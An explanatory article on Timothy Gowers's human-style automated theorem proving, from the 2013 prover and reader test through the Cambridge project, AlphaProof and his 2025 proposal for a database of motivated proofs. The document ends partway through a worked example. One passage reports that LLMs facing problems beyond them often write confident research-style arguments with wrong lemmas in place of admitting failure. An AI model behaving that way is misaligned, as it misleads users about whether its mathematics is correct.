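# Timothy Gowers on human-style reasoning and machine learning in automated mathematics

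## What a human-style theorem prover does

Timothy Gowers is a British mathematician, a professor at the Collège de France and a fellow of Trinity College, Cambridge. He won the Fields Medal in 1998 for work connecting functional analysis and combinatorics. Since about 2010 he has tried to program computers to find proofs the way mathematicians do, first with a few collaborators and later with a research group in Cambridge.

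Automatic theorem proving means programming a computer to find proofs of mathematical statements, not only to check proofs that people have already written. The main obstacle is the number of things a prover could try. At any point in an attempted proof there may be many logically valid next steps, each leading to further choices, so the possible sequences of steps form a search tree. With ten choices at each stage, a proof of twenty steps is one path among 10²⁰. A prover therefore has to prune the tree, discarding branches without exploring them. If it still goes down a bad branch, it has to backtrack to an earlier choice and try something else.

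Researchers have dealt with this in two main ways. Gowers's lecture abstract *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?* calls them machine-oriented and human-oriented. A machine-oriented prover exploits the speed and memory of computers, usually through large searches. A human-oriented, or human-style, prover finds proofs by the steps a mathematician would take, so it should need little searching. Human-style proving is a case of GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI". *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* (Gowers, April 2022) describes GOFAI as studying how people carry out a task until one understands it well enough to program a computer to do it.

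Three newer developments, large language models, reinforcement learning and Lean, matter for what came later, though the program described in this section uses none of them. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in text, and then usually trained further to solve problems. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding outcomes, such as a correct proof. Lean is both a formal language and a program that checks every step of a proof written in it.

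The human-oriented tradition is the older one. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) traces it to 1956 and the Logic Theory Machine, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built from the rules of thumb they observed themselves using to prove theorems in logic. In the following decade J. A. Robinson published resolution, a single rule of inference that was far more effective than earlier methods. Most of the field adopted it, although it required a prover to rewrite every statement in a barely readable standard form and often produced proofs that people could not follow. Woody Bledsoe in Texas returned to human methods in the 1970s, and his students Robert Boyer and J Moore built provers that always applied the least risky heuristic available from a ranked list. The more famous success came from the machine-oriented side in 1996,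 when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for six decades, after eight days of computing.

### The 2013 program

Gowers's co-author, Mohan Ganesalingam, studied mathematics before taking a doctorate in computational linguistics. The two spent three years working out how a prover should choose its steps and then about three weeks writing the program, according to their April 2013 post on Gowers's Weblog, *Answers, results of polls, and a brief description of the program*.

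The program represents a problem as a list of hypotheses, which it may assume, and a list of targets, which it still has to prove. It changes these lists one step at a time until no targets remain. The user supplies a library of definitions, standard results, rewriting rules and a few ready-made constructions. The program replaces a statement such as "A is open" with its definition only when there is a reason to, because experienced mathematicians also avoid unpacking definitions when they don't need to.

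Each step is a "move", an operation that changes the lists in a logically sound way. There are 27 types of move, in five groups. One group depends on metavariables, which are placeholders for objects that the prover will choose later, once the proof shows what properties they need.

| Group, from highest priority to lowest | What the moves do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove proved targets and hypotheses that have served their purpose | Drop "x is in A" after using it, if nothing else can combine with it |
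| Tidying | Put statements into a more convenient form | To prove that every x with property P has property Q, assume P for an arbitrary x and make Q the target |
| Applying | Use a hypothesis, a definition or a library result | From "x is in A" and "A is contained in B", deduce "x is in B" |
| Suspension | Introduce metavariables | Reason about a radius δ before choosing its value |
| Equality substitution | Replace one of two equal things with the other | Given x = y, write x for y everywhere |

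The program goes down the full list of 27 types of move, applies the first one it can, and then starts again from the top. The Boyer–Moore prover has the same design but uses different moves. Ganesalingam and Gowers had to get the order right, and their guiding principle was to put safe moves before dangerous ones. A move is safe if it is unlikely to lead to a dead end or to a step that has no role in the final proof. Splitting the hypothesis "x is in A and x is in B" into two loses nothing, so it has high priority. Expanding a definition is riskier, since the program cannot fold the definition up again and may lose a short high-level argument. Forwards reasoning, which deduces new hypotheses from old ones, comes before backwards reasoning, which replaces a target with something that would imply it. Suspension is near the bottom because mathematicians tend to treat it as a last resort.

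The principle does not settle every question, so Ganesalingam and Gowers also worked through many problems by hand, guessed at rules and corrected them when the results looked strange. They regarded the preference for forwards reasoning as provisional and had an example against it. When they asked the program to prove that the intersection of two subgroups H and K is a subgroup, nothing stopped it from deducing that the inverse of x lies in H at a point where only the product xy mattered.

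The program never backtracks. Ganesalingam and Gowers restricted themselves to what they call routine problems, meaning those that a good mathematician solves easily without backtracking, so a program that imitates people should not need to backtrack on them either. Other conditions restrict the program's moves further. For example, it may not substitute the same variable into the same hypothesis twice, and it may reason backwards only if that leaves a single new target to prove. When no move applies, it stops.

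One benefit of banning backtracking is speed. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2016), in *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output*, the journal version of the paper, report a running time of under a millisecond for the eight test problems supplied with the code. Failures are also easy to diagnose, because the program gets stuck in a single final state, and inspecting it usually reveals which fact the library lacked. But people do backtrack on difficult problems, while somehow keeping the amount of searching small, and a program confined to routine problems cannot show how they do this. Ganesalingam and Gowers deliberately postponed that harder question.

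### A worked example: the intersection of two open sets

A metric space is a set with a distance d(x, y) between any two of its points. A subset is open if, for each point x in it, there is a positive radius such that all points closer to x than that radius are also in the subset. The problem is to prove that if A and B are open, then so is A ∩ B, the set of points in both.

The program starts with two hypotheses, "A is open" and "B is open", and the target "A ∩ B is open".

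1. No reasoning move applies yet, so the program expands the definition in the target. A tidying move takes an arbitrary point x and adds the hypothesis that x is in A ∩ B. The target becomes: there is a radius δ such that every y with d(x, y) < δ is in A ∩ B.
2. It splits the new hypothesis into "x is in A" and "x is in B".
3. It reasons forwards. Since A is open and x is in A, there is a radius η such that every point within η of x is in A. The program deletes the two statements it has just used, and then does the same for B, which gives a second radius, θ.
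4. Only the target about δ now offers anything to do, and the program has no value for δ. It therefore turns δ into a metavariable and carries on as though it had chosen one. It takes an arbitrary y with d(x, y) < δ, and the target becomes "y is in A ∩ B". It also records that δ may not depend on y, since one radius has to work for every y.
5. The target splits into "y is in A" and "y is in B". Reasoning backwards, the program replaces these with d(x, y) < η and d(x, y) < θ, which would be enough to prove them.
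6. The library contains the fact that if a < b and b ≤ c, then a < c. The program already has d(x, y) < δ, so d(x, y) < η will follow if δ ≤ η. In the same way, d(x, y) < θ will follow if δ ≤ θ.
7. All that remains is to find a positive number δ that is at most η and at most θ. The library has a standard construction for this, the smaller of the two, so the program sets δ = min{η, θ} and stops.

The program reaches the formula δ = min{η, θ} last, after the attempted proof has produced the two conditions that δ must satisfy, so it never has to guess a value and test it. A textbook proof would often begin with the formula and leave the reader to work out why it was chosen. The program relies on its library for the minimum, which is reasonable for a fact of that kind, but this means that it completes the final step by looking something up.

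The program uses a simple method to turn these steps into prose. Each type of move has a template, which is a piece of text with gaps, though some moves, such as deletions, produce no text. The template for forwards reasoning has the form "since [facts], [deduced fact]". The program fills in the templates and puts the sentences in the order in which it made the moves. The result is correct but repetitive, so a second pass compares neighbouring sentences and removes repeated information. For example, "Since A is open and x ∈ A" becomes "Therefore, since A is open" when the previous sentence has established that x is in A. The proof above ends with "We may therefore take δ = min{η,θ} and we are done."

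Ganesalingam and Gowers required their prover's write-up to present the steps the prover actually took, including any long search. Without this requirement, a prover could find a proof by thoroughly mechanical means and hide them behind polished prose. Readable output is therefore some evidence about the method as well as the writing.

### The reader test

In March 2013 Gowers posted fifteen short proofs on his blog, three for each of five problems. For each problem, an undergraduate had written one proof, a PhD student another, and the program the third, and the three appeared in random order. Neither student knew the purpose of the exercise. Gowers asked readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style, without telling them that a computer was involved. He held back all comments until the end so that readers would not influence one another. No reader said they suspected that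 some of the authors might not be human. Many criticised the program's proofs, however, and on most of the problems they preferred the students' versions. One complaint was that the program explained at length how it had found the right δ, which its designers had intended it to do.

A second post, on 2 April, revealed that a program had produced one of the three write-ups for each problem and asked readers to identify it. Readers could choose a write-up and say whether they were sure or unsure, or answer that they had no idea. Gowers and Ganesalingam reported that around half of the voters identified the program, and that about half of those said they were sure. On the open-sets problem, 628 of 1,260 voters (50%) chose correctly, while 206 were sure of a wrong answer. The other four polls drew between 322 and 476 votes each, and the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 61%. Random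 guessing among the three would give 33%.

Readers could tell the difference to some extent, though not reliably. The figures are hard to interpret, partly because Hacker News linked to the post after a couple of days and brought in readers whose mathematical background is unknown. Gowers had noted the votes shortly before, and the proportions were broadly similar, although on one problem the undergraduate then had more votes than the program, 55 to 49. The program was easier to identify because its proofs all ended with "we are done", a pattern many voters spotted. But it also had the advantage of being tested on problems it had already solved, with a library suited to them. Ganesalingam and Gowers's modest conclusion that the output is not obviously the work of a computer seems about right. They add that the test could not show whether the program would fool mathematicians in particular.

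### What the program could and could not solve

Most of the problems the program solved come from the beginning of a course on metric spaces. It could prove that a closed subset of a complete space is complete, or that the preimage of an open set under a continuous function is open. It also proved some elementary statements about sets and functions. Its developers acknowledged that existing provers could already do all of this. They had given up some power, which they hoped to recover in later programs that built on the same methods.

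The program could not prove even that the limit of the sum of two convergent sequences is the sum of their limits, because that needs arithmetic with real numbers and it could handle little beyond their order. It also had no moves for proof by contradiction. Adding one would have been easy, but Ganesalingam and Gowers did not yet understand what prompts a mathematician to try it, and without that the program would have tried it in the wrong places. Problems that require inventing a mathematical object were even harder for the program. Their example is to find an infinite set of positive integers in which no two different members add up to a third. The odd numbers and the powers of 2 both work, but no routine steps lead from the problem statement to either.

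Perhaps the program's most telling weakness is that the user had to choose, for each problem, which facts to put in its library. Knowing what one may take for granted is a large part of mathematical skill. A referee for the journal asked for a proof that a continuous function pulls closed sets back to closed sets, and the program failed, although it could already solve a closely related problem. It succeeded once Ganesalingam and Gowers had added a rule about sequences, but the proof was long-winded because it established from scratch that continuous functions preserve limits. Adding that fact to the library made the proof short and natural. If the library contains too much, however, the program might prove that the sine function is continuous by citing the more advanced fact that it is differentiable.

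Gowers later worked with Ed Ayers and, separately, with Bhavik Mehta on provers that again used as little search as possible. Ayers's program, HumanProof, works inside Lean 3, so it combines human-like reasoning with formal checking, which the 2013 program lacked. In his Cambridge thesis, *A Tool for Producing Verified, Explainable Proofs*, Ayers argues that mathematicians avoid proof assistants because they do little to explain proofs, and that a system can explain its proofs well only if it constructs them much as a person would.

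## Why Gowers chose the human-style approach

On 28 April 2022 Gowers announced that the Astera Institute, a private foundation that funds science, had given him a grant to set up a small group in Cambridge to work on automatic theorem proving. The group would have up to three PhD students and two postdocs, and would run for about three years before assessing its progress. At the same time he published a 54-page manifesto, *How can it be feasible to find proofs?*. Machine learning was by then a very active area of theorem proving, but Gowers proposed to do without it. In the announcement he told potential applicants that the project probably wasn't a good fit if their instinct was to use machine learning or a large search.

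Gowers expected computers to overtake mathematicians, but he disagreed with machine-learning researchers about how to get there. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), the abstract of a talk in Cambridge, he predicted that computers would probably surpass humans at finding proofs within a few decades. In G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers* (2023), which the trading firm recorded at a symposium in 2022, he said that computers might put mathematicians out of business altogether, though estimates of when ranged from 10 to 200 years.

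### Why anyone can find a proof

Gowers started from a puzzle in logic. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether that program eventually stops. It follows that no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements have proofs, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any program stops. If a program stops, writing down each step as it runs gives a proof that it stops, and if it never stops, no such proof exists.

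Limiting the search to proofs up to some fixed length makes the problem solvable in principle but hardly helps in practice. A computer could check every string of symbols up to that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with the length. The group notes on the project's *About* page that this version of the problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such algorithm exists.

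Yet mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs. Gowers's explanation was that they look at only a tiny fraction of the statements one could write down, and that the proofs they find have far more structure than the formal definition of a proof requires. There may be short, true statements whose only proofs are bizarre and contain no ideas, and nobody will ever find those proofs. The project's main question was what makes a proof possible for people to find in a reasonable amount of time.

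Zhangir Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, describes the manifesto's programme using two collections. One contains every pair of a statement and its proof. The other, much smaller, contains only the interesting statements, each with a proof that gives real understanding. Gowers wanted to work out what distinguishes the smaller collection and why people can find the proofs in it, then use the answers to build a GOFAI prover as good as a human mathematician.

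Later that year, in *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm*, Gowers (2022) described the question in terms of graphs. Each point is a "problem state", a statement that remains to be proved, and an arrow joins one state to another if a permitted move turns the first into the second. The new state must always imply the old one, so a path from the original problem to the trivial statement TRUE is a proof. Computer scientists have general methods for finding shortest paths in graphs. The difficulty is to use the structure of mathematical statements and moves to find short paths much faster than those methods can.

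The group also had to decide which moves to permit. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, Gowers (2022) aimed to find a finite set of move types that would generate every proof people judge to be "motivated", meaning that no step seems to come from nowhere. A clear example of an unmotivated step is substituting a specific object unconnected to anything in the problem so far. If such a set exists, a prover can ignore all other logically valid steps, which would help explain how proofs can be found.

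Turing's theorem and P ≠ NP are about the worst case, and they limit human-style provers and neural networks equally. They give good reason to think that the proofs people find are special in some way. But they give no reason to think that anyone can write that structure down as rules, or that a neural network couldn't learn it from examples, so Gowers needed further arguments for GOFAI.

### Silly options

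One of these arguments was about backtracking. People seem to find proofs with remarkably little of it, and Gowers wanted to know how they prune the search tree so drastically. He therefore discouraged any search that a human mathematician would not also need to do, even if a computer could finish it easily. He wrote that letting a program try "silly" options that no person would consider was "running away from this absolutely central question".

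This makes more sense as a rule for a scientific experiment than as engineering advice. A program that tries a thousand pointless steps before finding the right one has still solved the problem, but its designers have learned nothing about how a mathematician would have known to skip the pointless ones.

The group found the rule hard to keep. *Minutes* (2022), its public record of meetings, includes a long discussion on 14 October of the problem about the intersection of two open sets. The 2013 program had expanded the definition in "A ∩ B is open" only because no better step was available. The group wanted a positive reason for the step and found one after some effort. To make progress, the program has to eliminate the expression A ∩ B. It can do this if it has a statement of the form "x is in A ∩ B", which splits into "x is in A" and "x is in B". Expanding the definition of "open" produces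 a statement of that form.

But the program could set itself plenty of other subtasks, most of them silly, and the group had to explain why the program would prefer this one. They concluded that it was probably unrealistic to expect a program to choose the right step every time, and that a better aim was to search very small trees and prune them heavily. The program might then consider a silly option but would quickly drop it if it produced nothing useful. Less than six months after the announcement, the group had therefore relaxed the rule, though they still excluded large searches.

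### Why large searches do not chain

Another argument against large searches was practical. The Cantab Capital Institute for the Mathematics of Information (CCIMI), a research centre in Cambridge, listed the work among its projects. According to CCIMI's *Human oriented automatic theorem proving*, one can combine large searches only a tiny number of times before the number of possibilities explodes.

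Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has three difficult stages, each with a million candidates to try, and that a computer can make a billion checks a second. If the computer can recognise the right candidate at each stage before moving on, it needs only three million checks, which take three thousandths of a second. If it can't tell whether an early choice was right until it reaches the end, it may have to try every combination, which means 10¹⁸ checks and about 32 years. A fourth stage of the same kind would increase the time to about 32 million years.

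The same thing happens with many small choices. The figures in this table are again purely illustrative.

| Average number of options per step | Paths of 20 steps | Paths of 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |
| 2 | about 1 million | about 10¹⁸ |
| 1.2 | about 38 | about 56,000 |

A prover would face an average of roughly 1.2 options per step if one step in four offered two options and the others only one. Halving the number of options at each step makes short proofs much easier to find, but a long proof is out of reach unless the prover can nearly always identify the right next step. According to the CCIMI description, mathematicians typically find proofs that lie deep in the search tree, so anyone who wants computers to find such proofs will have to learn at some point how to avoid large searches. This is easier to learn on simple problems, even ones that machine-oriented provers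 can already solve, which is why Gowers was happy to spend years on first-year exercises.

The argument is convincing against blind search but weaker against a search guided by a trained network, because a network that ranks the options well also reduces the number that the prover has to try. Gowers kept to the argument when language models became strong. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) suggested that their speed and wide knowledge might so far have hidden a combinatorial explosion.

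### Machine learning, hybrids and teaching

Gowers therefore also needed a reason to doubt that training could supply the guidance. In the announcement Gowers listed five weaknesses of machine learning that he thought mattered for mathematics:

- tasks that involve reasoning in an essential way
- using an ability learned on one task to do another
- learning from a small number of examples
- common sense
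- anything that takes genuine understanding and not just sophisticated mimicry

Gowers recommended the writings of the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet on these limitations, and he expected that there might be progress over the next few years. After readers commented on the post, he added a note saying that he had been unaware of progress already made on some of the difficulties.

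This list was the part of his case most likely to become outdated, and by his own account it already was, somewhat. It describes a fast-moving technology in one particular month, whereas his other arguments are about mathematics or about search in general. His point about small numbers of examples did have support from people who followed machine-learning provers closely. *A math ai minisurvey* (2022), a blog post from the following week, said that a lack of training data was holding back transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers would ideally learn from billions of proofs, and the post suggested generating large numbers of interesting problems in a narrow area such as Euclidean geometry. It also said that some of Gowers's questions had a standard machine-learning answer.

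Gowers's claims for the human-style approach had become more modest by this time. In the abstract of an earlier lecture at Microsoft, he had called a return to it "essential" for getting past the impasse in automatic theorem proving. On the project's *About* page, the group presented its work as a sensible bet. The group argued that nobody could yet predict the best mixture of rules and machine learning, and that because several teams were already working on the machine-learning side, one more team was likely to add more by trying something different. This is a good argument for funding a small group, even if GOFAI isn't the more promising of the two approaches.

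Gowers also thought GOFAI and machine learning could work together in the long run. He suggested in the announcement that GOFAI might reduce the options at each step to a small set, from which machine learning would then choose. According to the *About* page, the group would count it as a success to build a prover that occasionally asks its user to pick from a short list of moves, because someone could later train a machine to do the picking. The human-style approach would also show where rules are not enough, and if the group got stuck without machine learning, it might at least be at a new point.

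Gowers's remaining reason was that a prover could be useful without being powerful. He thought it reasonable to hope for useful programs within a few years, if only at the level of a first-year undergraduate. He argued that a program limited to fairly easy problems could still be valuable in teaching if it solved them in a human enough way to explain how it had found its proofs. Textbooks rarely explain this. The announcement contains no evidence from students, and some readers of the 2013 program's proofs had disliked being told at length where δ came from, though they were judging the proofs and not trying to learn from them. Still, this reason would hold even if another kind of prover turned out to be much stronger.

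### Could anyone write the rules down?

Azerbayev, a researcher in machine learning for mathematics, replied to the manifesto on the day it came out. He admired Gowers and expected the study of what makes proofs findable to be very fruitful. But he thought this study would not help anyone build a prover, and that the chance of successfully building a human-level GOFAI prover was exceedingly low.

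His argument depends on the idea of an "illegible" algorithm, one so complicated that people have next to no chance of discovering it and writing it down. If a task needs such an algorithm, the only hope is to have a computer search for one, which is what machine learning does. According to Azerbayev, the history of AI suggests that vision, speech, language and board games are all tasks of this kind. Researchers who tried to program them by hand would write a rule, find a case it didn't cover, and add another rule, only to find that the new rule had many exceptions of its own.

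He had two reasons for thinking that proving theorems requires an illegible algorithm. First, playing the board game Go at a human level seems to need one, and he would expect the tree of possible Go games to be far simpler than all the search trees of interesting theorems. Second, if mathematicians followed rules that could be written down, the best way to teach mathematics would be to teach those rules, and teachers would surely have discovered many of them by now. Instead, students still learn to prove theorems by doing a lot of exercises, and nobody has improved very much on books such as George Pólya's *How to Solve It*.

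The comparison with Go is the weaker of the two arguments. Gowers's whole claim was that the proofs people find have a structure that makes the size of the full tree irrelevant, and Azerbayev allowed that this might be true, although he thought it unlikely. The point about teaching is harder for Gowers to answer, because he had described his 2017 talk as in the spirit of Pólya, with the ultimate goal of educating computers instead of people. One possible answer is that hardly anyone had looked for the rules in the detail that a computer needs. The group wrote on its *About* page that the question of what makes proofs findable had received surprisingly little attention, and Azerbayev also said that it was barely studied. If so, the lack of progress since Pólya is only modest evidence that no such rules exist.

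Members of the group had similar worries. At a meeting on 7 October 2022 they discussed comments from one of them, Michal Buran, who feared that some of their "motivated" proofs were reconstructions after the event and that real discovery was messier. He also warned against "heuristic explosion", in which the group would add a new rule of thumb for every difficulty. Azerbayev describes GOFAI projects failing in much the same way. The remedy in the *Minutes* is to look for deeper principles that would replace many of the heuristics, but nobody could be sure that such principles existed.

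An example from the same meeting shows what was at stake. Suppose that some power of x is zero, say xⁿ = 0. The problem is to show that 1 + x has an inverse, meaning something that multiplies it to give 1. Textbooks tend to write down the answer, 1 − x + x² − x³ and so on up to the power n − 1, and check that it works, which is a rabbit out of a hat. Gowers proposed a way for a program to discover it:

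1. The only ingredients available are 1 and x, so build the inverse out of those.
2. The most general thing one can build from them is a polynomial in x, and since xⁿ = 0 it needs no powers above n − 1.
3. Write the polynomial as a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙ₋₁xⁿ⁻¹, with the coefficients as metavariables.
4. Multiply by 1 + x and require the answer to be 1. This gives a₀ = 1, then a₁ + a₀ = 0, then a₂ + a₁ = 0, and so on, so the coefficients are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The one term left over is a multiple of xⁿ, which is zero.

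Everything after the second step is routine. But some people at the meeting doubted that the account was really free of ideas that seem to come from nowhere, because they suspected that "try a polynomial" was a trick for this one problem. The group would have to show that trying a polynomial was an example of some very general way of reasoning. If every problem needed its own trick, Azerbayev would be right.

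### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a better-known argument from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claimed that general methods that use increasing amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during a typical research project, so building in knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system, and it does help for a while. Later the system's performance levels off, and a system based on search or learning overtakes it.

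Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Gowers's position closely resembles that of the chess researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. When a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. In Go, researchers worked hard to use human knowledge to avoid search, and Sutton says that all of this effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once others had learned to search effectively on a large scale. Sutton believed that search and learning were the two methods that could go on improving with more computation, and Gowers planned to use as little as possible of either.

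Gowers did not mention Sutton in the announcement, but he acknowledged that GOFAI had fallen out of favour partly for good reasons. He noted that it had stalled in many areas, while neural networks could tell dogs from cats even though nobody could write down rules for doing so.

Gowers also had a partial answer to Sutton, who complains that time spent on human knowledge is time not spent on methods that scale. This matters less when several other teams are already working on those methods. And Gowers had goals that would still matter even if a stronger prover existed. At a meeting in May 2022, the Cambridge computer scientist Mateja Jamnik stressed that the project needed clear criteria for success. Gowers replied that the manifesto's criteria were mainly about extending the range of proofs a program could find without cheating, but that theoretical progress would count too. Azerbayev similarly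 compared having a strong prover without a theory of proofs to having GPT-3, a language model from 2020, without a theory of meaning, and thought both would be unsatisfying.

The argument about chained searches, on the other hand, answers only half of Sutton's case. The number of possible games of chess or Go explodes too. Programs cope by looking some way ahead and then estimating how good the position is, so they don't have to follow every line to the end. In Go, they learned to make that estimate by playing against themselves. A prover that had learned to judge whether it was getting closer to a proof could avoid much of the explosion in the same way, without anyone understanding how it did so. Gowers's only argument against that possibility was his list of what machine learning could not yet do. The group even conceded on its *About* page that important aspects of finding proofs might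 rely on pattern recognition, at which machine learning is much better than rules, but it did not say which aspects.

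## From writing provers to recording how proofs are found, 2022–2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a prover trained with the same algorithm that had taught itself to play Go. DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Gowers marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems.

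### AlphaProof

Reinforcement learning suits board games because a program can always tell whether it has won. In mathematics a correct final answer isn't enough, since the argument leading to it may be wrong. Lean provides the missing signal by checking every step. But people had written very little mathematics in Lean, so there was not much for a machine-learning system to train on. Google DeepMind's solution had three stages:

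1. A version of Gemini, Google's LLM, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. For each problem, AlphaProof proposed possible answers and searched through steps in Lean for a proof or a disproof.
3. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the training process used it to improve AlphaProof's language model, which could then manage harder problems.

AlphaProof trained this way for weeks before the contest. During the contest, it also trained on its own variations of the contest problems until it found a full solution.

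AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem. One of these was the hardest problem in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. The contestants had nine hours for all six problems, while the systems took up to three days on a single one, so the comparison favors the systems in this respect. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand.

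Google DeepMind's announcement quotes Gowers as calling the program's ability to find a non-obvious construction "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) quotes from a thread on X in which he wrote more. He had no doubt that the students would have scored higher with as much time per problem as the machines had, but he expected the machines' times to come down. He thought mathematicians might be close to having a program that could answer a wide range of their questions, and that it was hard to say whether they were close to being redundant.

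Gowers's 2013 program could not construct unexpected objects at all. AlphaProof constructed one without anyone having written down how a mathematician would think of it, using the kind of large search that Gowers had excluded from his own project. It also got around the shortage of training data, which he and others had pointed to in 2022 as a weakness of machine learning. The year after AlphaProof's result, an LLM reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, according to Plus magazine's *proof assistants part 2*.

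### A more tentative defence

Gowers reconsidered the case for human-oriented proving in a talk at "Big proof", a workshop at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge that opened on 9 June 2025 with Ursula Martin's *Organiser's Welcome* (2025). According to the institute's abstract for the talk, *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, he had told the previous Big Proof meeting that it was important not to lose sight of the human-oriented approach, even though the machine-oriented one was more fashionable. AI had since greatly changed the discussion, and he would now argue, "but more tentatively", that understanding how mathematicians find proofs was still worth significant effort.

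This is a narrower claim than the one he made in 2022, when he hoped that such understanding would lead to a prover as good as a human mathematician. It could be true even if the best provers used none of that understanding. The abstract also notes that people "used to" contrast human-oriented proving with machine-oriented proving, and LLMs do fit that contrast badly, because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from what people have written.

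Gowers still thought LLMs had a weakness. A few weeks earlier, on 22 May, he had given a talk near Paris titled *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?* (2025). He published an answer to that question in September.

### Guess and check

On 22 September 2025, Gowers published *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, his first blog post since announcing the Cambridge project more than three years earlier. He wrote that LLMs were remarkably good at mathematics, at least compared with what he would have expected then. He thought the wrong kind of data was holding them back more than a lack of data.

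Mathematicians usually publish a proof without the thinking that led to it. A paper may state a lemma that seems to come from nowhere and explain its purpose only many pages later. The author rarely mentions the guesses that failed, or how examining each failure suggested a better guess. Papers also omit the reasoning that comes before a guess, such as noticing that no Abelian group (one in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter) can have the required property, so the search should be limited to non-Abelian groups.

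Gowers argued that this literature makes mathematics look like what he called guess and check. When a problem stops being routine, the solver often has to find an object with certain properties, or a lemma that splits the proof up nicely. The solver makes as intelligent a guess as possible, tests it, and guesses again if it fails. An LLM trained on a great many proofs can guess very well. Gowers had often been surprised when one easily found an object with a property that was hard to satisfy, but the answers gave him the impression that the LLM was using a technique it had seen before and treated as standard.

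Gowers saw a sign of the problem in how LLMs respond to questions that are too difficult for them. Very often they write something in the style of a research paper instead of saying that they can't find an answer. They state surprising lemmas and then argue that the lemmas do what is needed, but on close inspection the arguments turn out to be wrong. He thought this happened because a wrong lemma with a wrong justification looks much like a correct one, particularly if the justification is brief, so a statistical method can't easily penalise it.

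Others made similar complaints about the data. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) calls for moving from datasets that pair theorems with their proofs to records of the sequences of small tasks mathematicians carry out when creating new mathematics. It also recommends the "motivated proof", an idea it credits to Pólya in 1949, as a blueprint for better data.

### The plateau forecast

Gowers concluded that if this account of LLMs was correct, and if researchers continued with current approaches, the likely result was that "we will reach a plateau". Broadly speaking, the systems would be very good at any question that a mathematician with the right expertise and good instincts would find reasonably straightforward. They would struggle with anything else, including research-level problems, which are "almost by definition" the ones that experts don't find straightforward.

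Gowers warned that his view could change because the field was moving so fast, and he gave no date for the plateau. He thought LLMs would probably sometimes spot relatively easy arguments that the experts had missed, but said this would not mean they were really capable of research-level mathematics. He thought much of what he had written also applied to systems based on reinforcement learning, such as AlphaProof, "for slightly different reasons", which he did not explain.

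The exception for easy arguments makes the forecast harder to test. Many proofs look easy once found, so a defender of the forecast could attribute almost any single success to experts having missed an easy argument. A steady run of solutions to well-known open problems would be much harder to explain that way, and such a run came in 2026.

### Structured motivated proofs

Gowers's remedy was a database of proofs that show where their ideas come from. He hoped that an AI system trained on it would have an alternative to guessing and checking when it got stuck. He acknowledged that making a model unlearn its bad habits might be difficult, but he didn't think it was impossible.

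Gowers decided against asking mathematicians to describe how they had found their proofs. People forget within seconds where an idea came from. They also disagree about what is obvious and mean different things by "motivated". Such accounts can also reveal more about the person than about the mathematical reasons why anyone could have found the proof.

The database would therefore contain structured motivated proofs, each built only from a fixed set of standard moves. A contributor would not need to have found the proof this way, or at all. An entry would show that someone could reach the proof through a series of reasonable steps. In 2022 Michal Buran worried that the group's motivated proofs were reconstructions after the event. That worry applies here too, though a reconstruction may still be good training material if its steps work on other problems.

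Each move changes what Gowers calls the proof-discovery state, a formal description of someone's progress partway through a problem. Besides hypotheses and targets like those of the 2013 program, it can contain several questions, partial results and the logical relations among them. For example, it might record that one question is a special case of another, or that a positive answer to one would give a counterexample to another. The solver is usually concentrating on a single question, namely whether certain hypotheses imply a certain target.

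Some of the moves are ordinary forwards and backwards reasoning. The others need restrictions, because otherwise a user could bring in an unexplained idea.

| Move | What the user may do | What the rules should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Library extraction | Bring in a known result that is obvious in the context | A result that looks irrelevant and later turns out to help |
| Instantiation | Choose an object already present in the state, or one that is the smallest, largest or simplest of its kind | A surprising choice that takes a long process of thought to find |
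| Generalization | Change the statement in a purely logical way, for instance by dropping a hypothesis | Replacing "twice differentiable" with "upper semicontinuous", a different and much weaker condition |
| Specialization | Try a special case that would count as an obvious instantiation | Any other special case |

If no obvious object will do, the user can put in a metavariable. When a question is too hard, the solver can generalize or specialize it to get a related one. A solver who can't see the purpose of a hypothesis can try dropping it. If the result still holds, the hypothesis was unnecessary. If it fails, a counterexample may show how to use the hypothesis.

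### A worked example

Gowers explains library extraction with the problem of proving that f(z) = 1 for some real number z, where f(x) = exp(p(x)), p is a polynomial and exp is the exponential function. This is false for some polynomials, such as p(x) = x² + 1, for which f(x) is never less than e (about 2.7). The problem must therefore include a further hypothesis, and in the steps below p has odd degree, like x³ − 5x + 1. Gowers describes only the first two steps, and the others are one way to finish the proof.

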